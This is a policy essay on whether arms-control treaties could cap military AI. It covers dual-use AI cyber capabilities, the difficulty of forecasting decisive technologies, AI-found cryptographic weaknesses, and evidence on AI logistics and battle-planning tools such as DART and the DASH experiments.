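The study's appendix describes one attempt to police the means of production. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms manufacture in Germany, which had about 7,000 factories, many of them able to make both military and commercial goods. Allied inspectors had orders to separate general-use machinery from machinery meant for weapons. Many machines could do both, and one firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors had to keep returning for surprise visits, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war. The United States and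 China would negotiate as equals, so neither could impose such a system on the other.

### When one skill brings another

A single trained AI model may do hundreds of unrelated jobs, whereas a lathe that makes gun barrels can be switched only to similar work, such as making axles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as configurations of one model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An inspector who examined only the underlying model would find no boundary between the permitted and restricted domains, because the developer adds that boundary afterwards and could remove it.

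Training can also produce a skill that nobody aimed for, and computer security is the clearest example. Much security work consists of reading code and noticing where it will fail, which programmers also do when fixing bugs. Anthropic did not optimise Sonnet 5 for cyber tasks and thinks any cyber skill it has probably comes from its general abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likewise attributes the security skills of a stronger model from April 2026 to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic (2026) believed this model could "reshape cybersecurity" and brought in companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft to help secure critical software.

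Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, support the claim that Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks was real. The institute found that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. In controlled tests, with explicit instructions and network access, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

The model's general ability had jumped as well. It scored 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to figures in a discussion of the LessWrong article *Over eight months of progress in two*. That trend had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so the model was roughly five months ahead of it. This is what we would expect if general skill caused the cyber skill, though one model cannot show that it did.

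Some sceptics think the alarm was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that GPT-5.5, a general model from the rival company OpenAI, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt the scale of the danger, but it makes the problem harder for a treaty, because two competing companies had reached a similar level of cyber skill with general models.

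A treaty that capped cyber weapons but not programming tools could therefore miss the main source of cyber capability. Capping programming tools would affect the whole software industry. A limit on how general a system can be might not help much, because a system that only wrote and repaired code could count as narrow. It is uncertain how much cyber skill such a system would gain, since the evidence comes from models with broad training. Negotiators could instead require every powerful coding system to be tested for cyber skill, whatever its stated purpose, and apply the cap to the result.

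This kind of spillover is probably weaker for tools trained on data from specialised sensors. There is little reason to expect a program trained on sonar recordings to become good at planning convoys. Submarine tracking should therefore be easier to treat as a separate domain than anything involving code or language.

### Whether AI can be counted and capped

Some critics reject the whole exercise. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, accuses Washington and Beijing of a category error. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number, but the paper describes AI as "a general-purpose enabling capability" and argues that states compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, engineers and electricity. It gives the example of a model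 that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a fraudulent email campaign at noon and helps to design proteins in the evening, without any change that an inspector could count.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument, and that its ideas came out of a conversation with Claude. That origin doesn't determine whether the argument is sound. They also oppose a treaty for political reasons. They expect China to cheat while American law makes the United States comply, and they would rather deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

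Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that states can regulate particular military uses of AI even though AI is more like electricity than like a submarine. They agree that banning all military AI would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". But between 1868 and 1936, states signed agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft and submarines without trying to restrict chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Wood and colleagues also treat AI as an enabling technology, and conclude that regulators should deal with it one type of system at a time.

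Several of the industrial-age agreements failed, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that defining a submarine was not the problem. The rules required a submarine to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed it to attack by even a lightly armed one. Germany tried to comply at first in the First World War. The clear definition made the rule possible, but following it in combat was too dangerous for submarines.

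Verification is harder for AI than it was for submarines, because a "smart" weapon can look exactly like a "dumb" one and its owner can update the software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting things that outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, not just those with nuclear warheads. This approach again divides military AI by weapon type, and it works only where the AI is inside a weapon. Lamberth and Scharre concede that a rival probably could not observe AI in nuclear command and control. A rival probably could not observe a scheduling tool on a headquarters server either.

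The category-error objection is strong against a treaty with a single entry called "military AI", but weaker against caps on narrow tools that accompany a generality limit. The generality limit would restrict the model that moves from law to fraud to proteins in a day, and a submarine tracker cannot switch fields like that. The objection still applies to narrow tools with several uses. Negotiators could define strike-scheduling software in one sentence, but an inspector who approved a convoy scheduler would have no way of knowing whether it was being used to plan air raids the next day.

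## Whether decisive domains can be foreseen

Negotiators who want to list decisive domains in advance must name a domain, rank it against the others, estimate when the technology will be ready, and judge how large an advantage it will give. Success at one task does not guarantee the rest. A forecaster who wrote in 1996 that swarms of armed drones would one day destroy ground targets had named a domain, but a negotiator reading that forecast would still have needed to know whether drones would matter more than laser weapons, whether to expect them in 2005 or 2025, and whether they would win wars or only battles.

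### Lists that governments have made

Governments have drawn up many lists of important technologies, usually to decide what to fund or protect rather than what to give up. When Japan emerged as a technological rival in the 1980s, American agencies, academics and industry associations published dozens of these lists. The Defense Department issued one every year from 1989 to 1992, naming twenty technologies critical to the quality of American weapons. Ding and Dafoe compared lists and policies from this period with their own formula for strategic assets, and found that some assets had been wrongly labeled strategic and others wrongly left out.

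Most of the false positives were categories that were too broad. In 1986 a Commerce Department report announced a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, and Washington responded with councils, commissions and institutes. But the department's high-tech category of "Office and Computing Machines" included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, they found a surplus of $3.5 billion for 1985 to 1988 instead of a deficit of $17 billion.

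Four influential reports included biotechnology, mainly for its medical uses. None addressed whether federal funding was already sufficient. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought private efforts were going so well that Congress might move some basic biomedical research money to uses in farming, chemicals and waste management.

In 1986 the US government mistakenly declared the entire machine tool industry strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports from Japan and other countries. Many machine tools were standard models that no single country dominated. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were beginning to reduce American dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe think officials should have concentrated on a few products that Japan did dominate, such as grinders for ceramics.

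The best example of a false negative is a rayon fibre used in American missiles and rockets. In November 1988 its only producer, Avtex, announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. Certifying another source would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last, so the government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep the company open. Defence planners had thought hard about missiles, but the Pentagon ranked the technologies on its lists by their importance to weapons, without considering who supplied the parts.

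Software was a different kind of miss. The 1990 plan included "software producibility" among its twenty technologies, but Pentagon officials underestimated how much depended on it. At the time, American weapons systems used about 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon promoted a standard language, Ada, but the budget of the office in charge peaked at $7 million, and the Air Force sent nobody to a conference on enforcing common standards.

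These verdicts need some care because Ding and Dafoe judge the lists by whether a technology needed attention from the top of government, not whether it could be decisive in a war. Some verdicts also depended on events outside the technology. Japan's later economic troubles, for example, weakened its machine tool industry and removed the long-term threat to the United States, which a panel of engineers could hardly have predicted from studying machine tools.

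The lists were weakest at ranking technologies. A review of six reports from 1987 to 1991 found that they used broad definitions and differed in their criteria, methods and time horizons. In 1990 the government set up a National Critical Technologies Panel, which published no criteria and relied on the judgment of its 13 members. The government had trouble explaining its own ranking, and a treaty would need at least two rival governments to agree on one.

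Later attempts have not gone much more smoothly. A 2018 American law told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" for export control. That October the Treasury was already using the phrase to decide which foreign investments to examine, although nobody had defined it, as Ding and Dafoe point out. Commerce asked for comments on fourteen broad categories of emerging technology in November 2018 and turned to foundational technologies in 2020. In 2022 it gave up trying to distinguish the two. Meanwhile it added specific items to its control lists a few at a time, so officials seem to have found it easier to list individual items than to define the general category.

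The Pentagon's current list of "critical technology areas" is newer than most weapons programmes. In November 2025 its research chief, Emil Michael, cut the list from fourteen areas to six. All fourteen had been in the Pentagon's 2023 science and technology strategy, according to McKenzie (2025), in *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List*. "Fourteen priorities in truth means no priorities at all," Michael said in a video quoted in Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics*. The current six are applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (resupplying troops under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, directed energy and hypersonics. The new list adds an entry for logistics and no longer has separate entries for microelectronics or renewable energy.

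Michael promised that the six areas would bring the "most decisive advantage on the battlefield", but the criteria for choosing them were more administrative. Breaking Defense reports that officials asked whether an area matched the defence secretary's priorities, whether it suited development "sprints" of 12 to 36 months, and whether it needed coordination from Michael's office. An area could fail all three tests and still decide a war in 2040. The list also became shorter partly because its entries became broader. Wireless technology, cyber and quantum science now share one heading, while applied AI covers uses from office paperwork to front-line combat. Such broad entries are convenient in a budget, because officials can settle the details later, but they would be of very little use to an inspector.

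Michael also worried that each new technology chief would add favourites until the list became endless. He told a conference that areas left off would still receive money, and McKenzie notes that long-term innovation would stay with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Leaving an area off such a list is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon thinks it unimportant. Budget lists show that officials can name many plausible technologies, but the lists are a poor guide to which ones a treaty should cap.

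### How often forecasters have been right

Individual forecasters have a better record than these lists would suggest. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti, both then at the US Army Research Laboratory, scored predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. They extracted 81 statements, such as "A robotic (unmanned?) ground vehicle will be used as a scout", from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, the findings of an Army project and a war novel by an intelligence officer.

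Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements independently, each marking only those in their own fields. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had tested and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

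The average score was 0.76, with large differences between fields.

| Field | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The top three fields all deal with information. Of their 38 predictions, 36 were at least half right, compared with 30 of the 43 about physical equipment. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. An older study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found the same pattern, with about 80 percent right for computers and communications and less than half right elsewhere. It attributed the difference to computing power already getting steadily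 cheaper. Since most military AI processes information, these results are encouraging for anyone trying to list the decisive domains in advance.

The score of 0.76 is less encouraging than it seems, because it means only that about three quarters of the predicted technologies appeared. A treaty drafter needs to know what share of the important technologies somebody had predicted. A forecaster who made one safe prediction would score 1.0 and miss everything else. Kott and Perconti call the failure to account for missed technologies "a far more profound limitation" than the others they discuss, and they did not try to count the technologies that nobody foresaw.

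Some of the predictions were also fairly safe. One was that a tank would fire laser-guided munitions, a modest step from the laser-guided bombs that American aircraft had dropped on Vietnam. The 81 statements also include contradictory predictions, that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have laser weapons, and a negotiator in 1999 would have had to choose between them.

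Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, purely naval or purely air operations, and technologies too sensitive to assess from public sources. Those exclusions cover most tools for coercing a nuclear power, including submarine tracking, so the high score is mainly evidence about land warfare.

The score also does not measure the size of an advantage. The judges ignored how widely armies had adopted a technology and how much it had changed the fighting, because both depend on whether a war breaks out. Publishing a correct forecast evidently does not persuade an army of its importance. Three of the five sources predicted swarms of armed drones, and that forecast was available to the United States for 25 years, but on Ferguson's account the country still went to war with Iran in 2026 without a large drone force.

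Forecasters do much worse when they have to give a date. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which counted a forecast as successful only if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2026 for 2046 would succeed if the event came between 2040 and 2052. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time, and longer ones only 14 percent.

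Much of the gap between 14 percent and 0.76 may come from different scoring rules. A technology predicted "by 2020" passed Kott and Perconti's test if it arrived in 2001, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted it as badly mistimed. The two studies also looked at different technologies, so the comparison is rough. Another forecasting project claims much better timing, with average errors of three years late or one year early for forecasts made ten years ahead. Still, a negotiator should trust a forecast that a technology will arrive more than a forecast of when it will arrive.

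In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median survey forecasts with actual results on several benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Forecasters expected 40 percent on a very hard mathematics test, and the best result was 40.7 percent. They expected 60 percent on simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6 percent. Their clearest failure was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

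That miss complicates listing capped domains in advance. Cyber warfare was among the easiest fields to predict in Kott and Perconti's study, yet AI forecasters misjudged it more than any other field in 2025. The results are compatible because the earlier forecasters only had to say that cyber weapons would exist. Those in the survey had to predict how good AI would be by a certain date, which is much closer to what someone setting a capability cap would need to know.

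### Ranking the risks of military AI

American and Chinese experts have tried to rank the dangers more systematically in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The dialogue produced three methods for deciding which military uses to govern first. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* sets out these methods for crises that begin when an AI system fails or a government uses one dangerously.

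The most familiar method multiplies the probability of a harmful event by its seriousness. A one in a hundred chance of killing a million people would count the same as a one in ten chance of killing 100,000. But Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of even a broad category of AI crisis. Experts can guess, but a Chinese and an American guess could differ by a factor of ten, with no evidence to show which is more accurate.

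Another method avoids probabilities by counting scenarios. Analysts take a category such as reconnaissance or command and control, list the ways it could set off a crisis, and give it more weight the more ways they find. Sisson says that "not all scenarios are foreseeable", so the weights will be incomplete. They may also be skewed toward the categories people have already studied most, because planners have spent decades imagining how early-warning systems could start a nuclear war and much less time on how software for spare parts could.

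The remaining method ranks systems by how soon they will be ready for military use. It relies on forecasts of product development, which analysts must keep revising. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, considers it perhaps the most practical of the three but warns that "immature" technologies may suddenly leap ahead. He suggests putting mature systems first while watching the others. This is sensible for a government that reviews its plans every year, but it suits a treaty less well because negotiations are slow. Talks in Geneva have spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons alone, and a technology that looks immature when such talks begin may be in service before they end.

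Sisson sees no reason to trust any one of the three methods more than the others. All three also measure the danger of a crisis, especially to civilians, rather than the danger that one side will gain a lasting lead. A drone that misidentifies targets could rank high on such a list without giving anyone a decisive advantage, while a reliable submarine tracker that could give one might rank low because it is less likely to cause accidents.

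The participants propose limits despite the uncertainty. Colin Kahl, one of the American contributors, proposes extending the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch with a pledge that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems. Sun wants the leading powers to agree on categories of military AI that are strictly off limits. Neither proposal needs a complete ranking, because people on both sides can already see that a few uses are exceptionally dangerous.

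### Codes and code-breaking in late 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, has recently tested all four kinds of foresight. Much of the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small things to do certain calculations far faster, could solve some of them, so governments and companies have begun moving to post-quantum cryptography. This uses problems that should be too hard for both kinds of computer. The leading versions use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

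On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results about lattices. Unreleased Claude models found them, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The most prominent was a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, the type used in the American cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

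A panel of cryptographers, some of whom had seen the results two weeks earlier, judged that the lattice cryptography standards were not broken. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the standards as people use them than older attacks that were already far out of reach. The attack matters because each increase in key length would add less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. The panel expected the attack to improve soon but could not tell whether improvements would make it practical. Other results in the set strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

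Two days later officials called for a faster switch to post-quantum systems, for a different reason. AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting codes in current use. The NSA (2026), the American agency that makes and breaks codes, advised operators of national security systems to speed up the switch immediately. American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies joined the appeal, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026). The American agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (EconoTimes, 2026).

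On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) added that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain codes that internet security relies on. These are mathematical flaws as old as the codes themselves. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies are withholding their methods.

Code-breaking was already a recognized domain. Britain read German naval codes in the Second World War, and states have since built large agencies to break codes. An earlier NSA (2026) announcement, from the autumn, had set out measures to protect national security systems from quantum computers. A treaty that listed "code-breaking" would have covered what the AI models found, but one that listed "quantum computers that can break codes", the danger everyone had been preparing for, might not have.

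The evidence on ranking is mixed. Neither the Pentagon's list of fourteen areas nor its list of six includes cryptography by name, although quantum science and cyber are closely related to it. The omission probably reflects which office pays for the work more than any belief that cryptography is unimportant, since the NSA had been treating it as a priority.

The forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Both were among the world's best-informed forecasters of what AI could do, yet they had to revise their schedules because of what their own models could do. The review panel, CIRG, takes this uncertainty for granted and recommends systems in which engineers can quickly replace one code with another, so that security depends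 less on predicting when a particular code will be broken.

If a state had found the weaknesses first and kept them secret, it might have read a great deal of its rivals' traffic. Outsiders cannot yet judge how large this advantage could have been, because there is no public information on which systems are affected, how much an attack costs or how quickly the victims would have noticed. The advantage might have ended once the victims changed their codes, though the state could still have read anything it had recorded before then. A cap on code-breaking would have needed an exception for defenders, because the companies found the weaknesses by testing whether their models could find them.

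### Catching every domain on the list

If three domains turn out to be decisive and a list has an 80 percent chance of including each one, independently of the others, the chance that it includes all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. That chance falls as the number of decisive domains rises.

| Chance of catching each domain | All of three | All of five | All of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
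| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

To have an 80 percent chance of catching all three, negotiators would need about a 93 percent chance of catching each one. The 80 percent figure is an illustrative assumption. Kott and Perconti's 0.76 does not support it, because that score measures how many predictions came true, not how many important technologies forecasters predicted.

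Independence is also an assumption, and probably a false one. The same officials would choose all the entries, so a habit of thinking only about weapons could make them miss several support tools at once. If they always missed either all three domains or none, the chance of listing all three would rise to 80 percent, but the chance of listing none would rise from under 1 percent to 20 percent. If they never missed more than one, the chance of listing all three would fall to 40 percent. In every case, the list would include 2.4 of the three domains on average.

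Whether 51 percent is alarming therefore depends on how much harm one omission could do. If a single unlisted tool could let a state disarm its rival, listing the other two would do little to protect the rival. An average of 2.4 out of three would be a good result for a treaty if rivals could usually adapt in time, as they did to most earlier weapons.

A defender of lists can also reply that the premise about foresight combines naming broad fields, which is easier, with harder tasks such as predicting when they will matter. People have often named broad fields correctly. The Pentagon listed software in 1990, writers of the 1990s predicted drone swarms, and code-breaking needed no prediction. Negotiators can also list a field without knowing the timing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit although no state had stationed any there. Acting early may even help, since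 states do not yet have the weapons they would otherwise need to scrap.

This reply is persuasive for bans but less so for caps. A ban on nuclear weapons in orbit sets the limit at zero, whereas a capability cap has to specify how good a system may be. An entry broad enough to cover unforeseen developments will also cover a great deal of ordinary business. A treaty written in 2020 could easily have named code-breaking, but its drafters would have had to choose a permitted level of skill six years before AI models found weaknesses that human cryptographers had not made public. They would also have had to word the limit so that banks could still test their own security.

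## Logistics and military planning

Treaty drafters need no special foresight to list logistics, the work of moving and supplying armed forces. The Pentagon already includes resupply under attack among its six critical technology areas. A superhuman planning tool would reliably make better plans than the best human staff, and make them faster. Judging how much such a tool would help an army is harder than listing logistics, and so is writing a limit on it that an inspector could check.

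### How better planning could change a war

Suppose two armies have the same soldiers, trucks and aircraft, but only one has such a tool. The figures in this example are invented.

The tool would start with demand forecasting, predicting what each unit will use before it runs out. A brigade burns 100 tons of fuel a day on average, and the forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of 20 tons. To have enough on about 98 days in 100, the brigade needs a reserve of twice that error, or 40 tons. Halving the error would cut the reserve to 20 tons, freeing 200 tons across ten brigades for other uses. American logisticians tried a rough version of this by hand in Iraq. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sense-and-Respond Logistics* describes how, when just-in-time deliveries faltered, they stopped waiting for requests and tried to work out from events what the troops would need.

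The next job is routing, or choosing which vehicles take which roads. When convoys may be attacked, the best road depends on what the enemy expects. Suppose the enemy can ambush one of two roads each night, and an ambush destroys half of a convoy on the open road but only a quarter of one on the forest road. A commander who always uses the forest road will lose a quarter of every convoy once the enemy notices. A tool that picked the open road at random one night in three would cut the expected loss to a sixth, wherever the enemy waited. Real problems involve thousands of vehicles and a map that changes whenever a bridge is destroyed. *Darpa's Crisis Code* (2005) describes an early attempt by DARPA, in which a thousand small programs on 100 computers were supposed to plan a 180-day deployment with 45 percent of the infrastructure destroyed.

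Positioning spares means sending parts to the right base before anything breaks. If 60 of an air force's 100 aircraft can fly and the rest are waiting for parts, raising the number to 75 gives it a quarter more usable aircraft without building any. The US Air Force already has a program called PANDA for predicting maintenance needs, and Wood and colleagues note that such methods follow those of civilian airlines. They also warn that an aircraft's data is often lost when it crashes, so the worst failures may be missing from the records used to train the tool. They add that in a war of attrition a commander may want only basic repairs on aircraft that will probably be lost soon, which a tool trained on peacetime records might not handle well.

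Finally, the tool would generate courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out which units do what, where and in what order. It could produce thousands, discard those that need more fuel or time than is available, simulate the enemy's likely replies to the others and rank the results. Planning speed matters because it affects tempo, the rate at which a force completes the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. If one side completes two cycles while the other completes one, the slower side keeps issuing orders for a situation that has already changed.

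### DART and the Gulf War

The United States had a large test of computerised planning after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The US Army had no plan ready to execute, but over six months it selected nearly 300,000 troops and more than a million tons of equipment and supplies for deployment to Saudi Arabia, according to *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield* (Stucker and Kameny, 1993).

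The early airlift was chaotic. *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast* (Matthews and Holt 1995), an official history, recounts that the theatre command changed its airlift priorities seven times in one day. In the first three days of September, one division cancelled 53 flights. One aircraft flew to Oklahoma to collect a medical unit that was not ready to leave. Many units did not know how to use the central planning system or did not trust it, so for a time commanders sent a transport aircraft to a few bases every hour and loaded whoever was there.

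The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) was DARPA's attempt to speed up logistics planning. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first significant American military use of AI. A planner could call up thousands of records of troops and cargo, change them in groups, assign them to aircraft, ships and ports, and run a simulation to see whether everything would arrive on time. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) reported that the time between running a simulation and changing the plan in response had fallen from days to minutes. The specification required that a staff be able to refine a 30-day plan with about 7,000 movements within six hours and compare three courses of action within two hours.

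It is unclear how much of this gain came from AI. Berliner and colleagues, who worked for the contractors on the project, wrote that older systems already performed all the major functions in some form. They blamed the delays mainly on outdated tools and noted that businesses and universities already had the technology that military planners lacked. Much of the improvement probably came from putting a modern database, with maps and menus, on the planner's desk.

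DART is best known for the claim that its savings repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. In *Smart Planning*, Tate (1996) cites a 1994 US Department of Commerce report for the bigger claim that DART repaid thirty years of AI research spending by the entire US government. The department's researchers gathered information through a questionnaire and expert advice, according to a summary of its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, so the figure may have started as an estimate.

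The timing also counts against the claim. The deployment began in August, but the prototype did not reach the American command in Europe until November, after the most disorderly part of the airlift. Matthews and Holt call DART a success there without putting a value on it. DARPA's long catalogue of its successes (DARPA 1997), which includes the stealth fighter and the computer mouse, has no entry for DART. This is weak evidence, because DARPA left out technologies whose history it could not document clearly. A credible figure would also need an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without DART, and Tate gives none. The claim is unproven in either version. It would have been much easier for DART to repay the $66 million that DARPA and the Air Force committed to the research programme behind it between 1989 and 1998.

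### Machine plans against human plans

The most direct recent evidence comes from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments that compare planning software with human staff. The Air Force held the second, DASH 2, in Las Vegas in August 2025 (Henley, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). The software made each recommendation in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without it. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that, after two weeks of development, the software was about as accurate as people.

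Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software made attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters he expected people to have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The Air Force mentioned one case in which 70 percent of recommendations were valid, though it thought a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of every 300 plans would fail, and checking all 300 would take an officer five hours at one minute each. Checking could therefore take up much of the time saved, unless staff looked only at the few plans that the software ranked highest.

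The gap in quality was larger in DASH 3, in September 2025. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool's plans were 97 percent viable, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The release also says the machines were "up to 90% faster", which would mean about two minutes, not less than one.

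This comparison favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human results. The best human team may have done much better than 48 percent, and the average tool may have done worse than 97 percent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the scenario involved several services and was of a kind Air Force training does not usually cover. That put the staff at a disadvantage, although they would probably also face problems they had not practised in a real war.

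There is less evidence about tools already in service. Mishra and colleagues credit Palantir's MetaConstellation with helping Ukraine to locate Russian troops and strike them accurately during the liberation of Kherson. But the strikes also required long-range weapons, and nobody can know how the campaign would have gone without the software. Wood and colleagues cautioned in February 2026 that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without much scrutiny. At most, the case shows that an army found the tool worth using, which is a much lower standard than superhuman performance.

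Exercises have limits that better scoring would not remove. Judges can check whether a plan has enough fuel and whether the aircraft can arrive in time, but they cannot know how a real enemy would respond. An opponent who learned what the software looked for could feed it false signs, such as dummy fuel depots. An experiment lasting a few days also cannot reproduce months of losses, exhausted staff and damaged networks. Even Desert Shield was a mild test, because Iraq did little to disrupt the deployment, as Stucker and Kameny note.

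### Whether the advantage could be decisive

The argument that planning tools could be decisive is strongest for long wars, where the side that keeps more of its force in action tends to wear the other down. For example, two armies might each start with 1,000 vehicles and have 100 knocked out every week. One repairs 60 a week, and the other, with better forecasting and better-placed spares, repairs 80. If those rates hold, the gap between them grows by only 20 vehicles a week, but after 25 weeks the first army has no vehicles left and the second still has 500.

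But the second army can repair 80 vehicles only if it has the parts and the mechanics. A supply chain delivers no more than its most limited stage can handle. If ships can bring 6,000 tons a day, ports can unload 10,000 and trucks can carry 8,000, the front receives 6,000, and even perfect truck routing would not increase that amount. Planning can increase what the ships deliver only by reducing waste. If a fifth of sailings are wasted, eliminating all the waste would increase useful shipping by a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Some shipping was wasted in 1990 because units could not track their cargo once it left and sometimes ordered the same item several times.

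Poor data can also be the main limit on planning. In February 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American forces in the Gulf, complained that a fifth of the 71,800 troops who had arrived since mid-January were missing from the deployment database. No scheduler could have arranged food and transport for some 14,000 people whom nobody had entered. General Hansford Johnson, the head of the transport command, called the problem "garbage in-garbage out". Berliner and colleagues also concluded that once DART had made analysis fast, the main constraint was the planner's ability to use it. This constraint should matter less with a superhuman tool, which would need less expert guidance, but someone would still have to record which troops had arrived.

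Travel time also limits the benefit of faster planning. The best machines in DASH 3 saved about 18 minutes per plan. If aircraft then needed an hour to reach their targets, the time from the start of planning to the attack would fall from 79 minutes to 61, a 23 percent reduction. The saving would be negligible for an armoured division that takes three days to move, but for a missile with a flight time of five minutes, the total would fall from 24 minutes to six. A mobile missile launcher that fires and drives away within ten minutes would escape the slower missile attack, but might not escape the faster one if the attacker had already found it.

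Supply planning is therefore unlikely to give a decisive advantage on its own. It could tip an evenly matched war, but its benefits build up over months, which gives the rival time to buy similar software or change its tactics. Fast strike planning is more worrying because it could threaten the mobile launchers that some countries rely on for nuclear retaliation, but the planning software would be only one part of a system that also needs sensors and missiles.

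### Whether a cap could be written

A cap must specify what it covers, a unit of measurement and a limit. For logistics, the unit and the limit are fairly easy to choose. The treaty could limit how close a scheduling tool may come to the best known solutions on a set of test problems. It is much harder to define which software the cap covers, because military and civilian logistics software overlap. *The DARPA advanced logistics project* compares the military problem with those of FedEx and UPS, which route parcels minute by minute, and of Ford and General Motors, which must keep the right stock in their factories. DARPA launched an $80 million logistics project in 1996. In its catalogue a year later, it wrote that the best way to bring a technology into the military was often to give it to industry first, so that the armed forces could buy the finished product.

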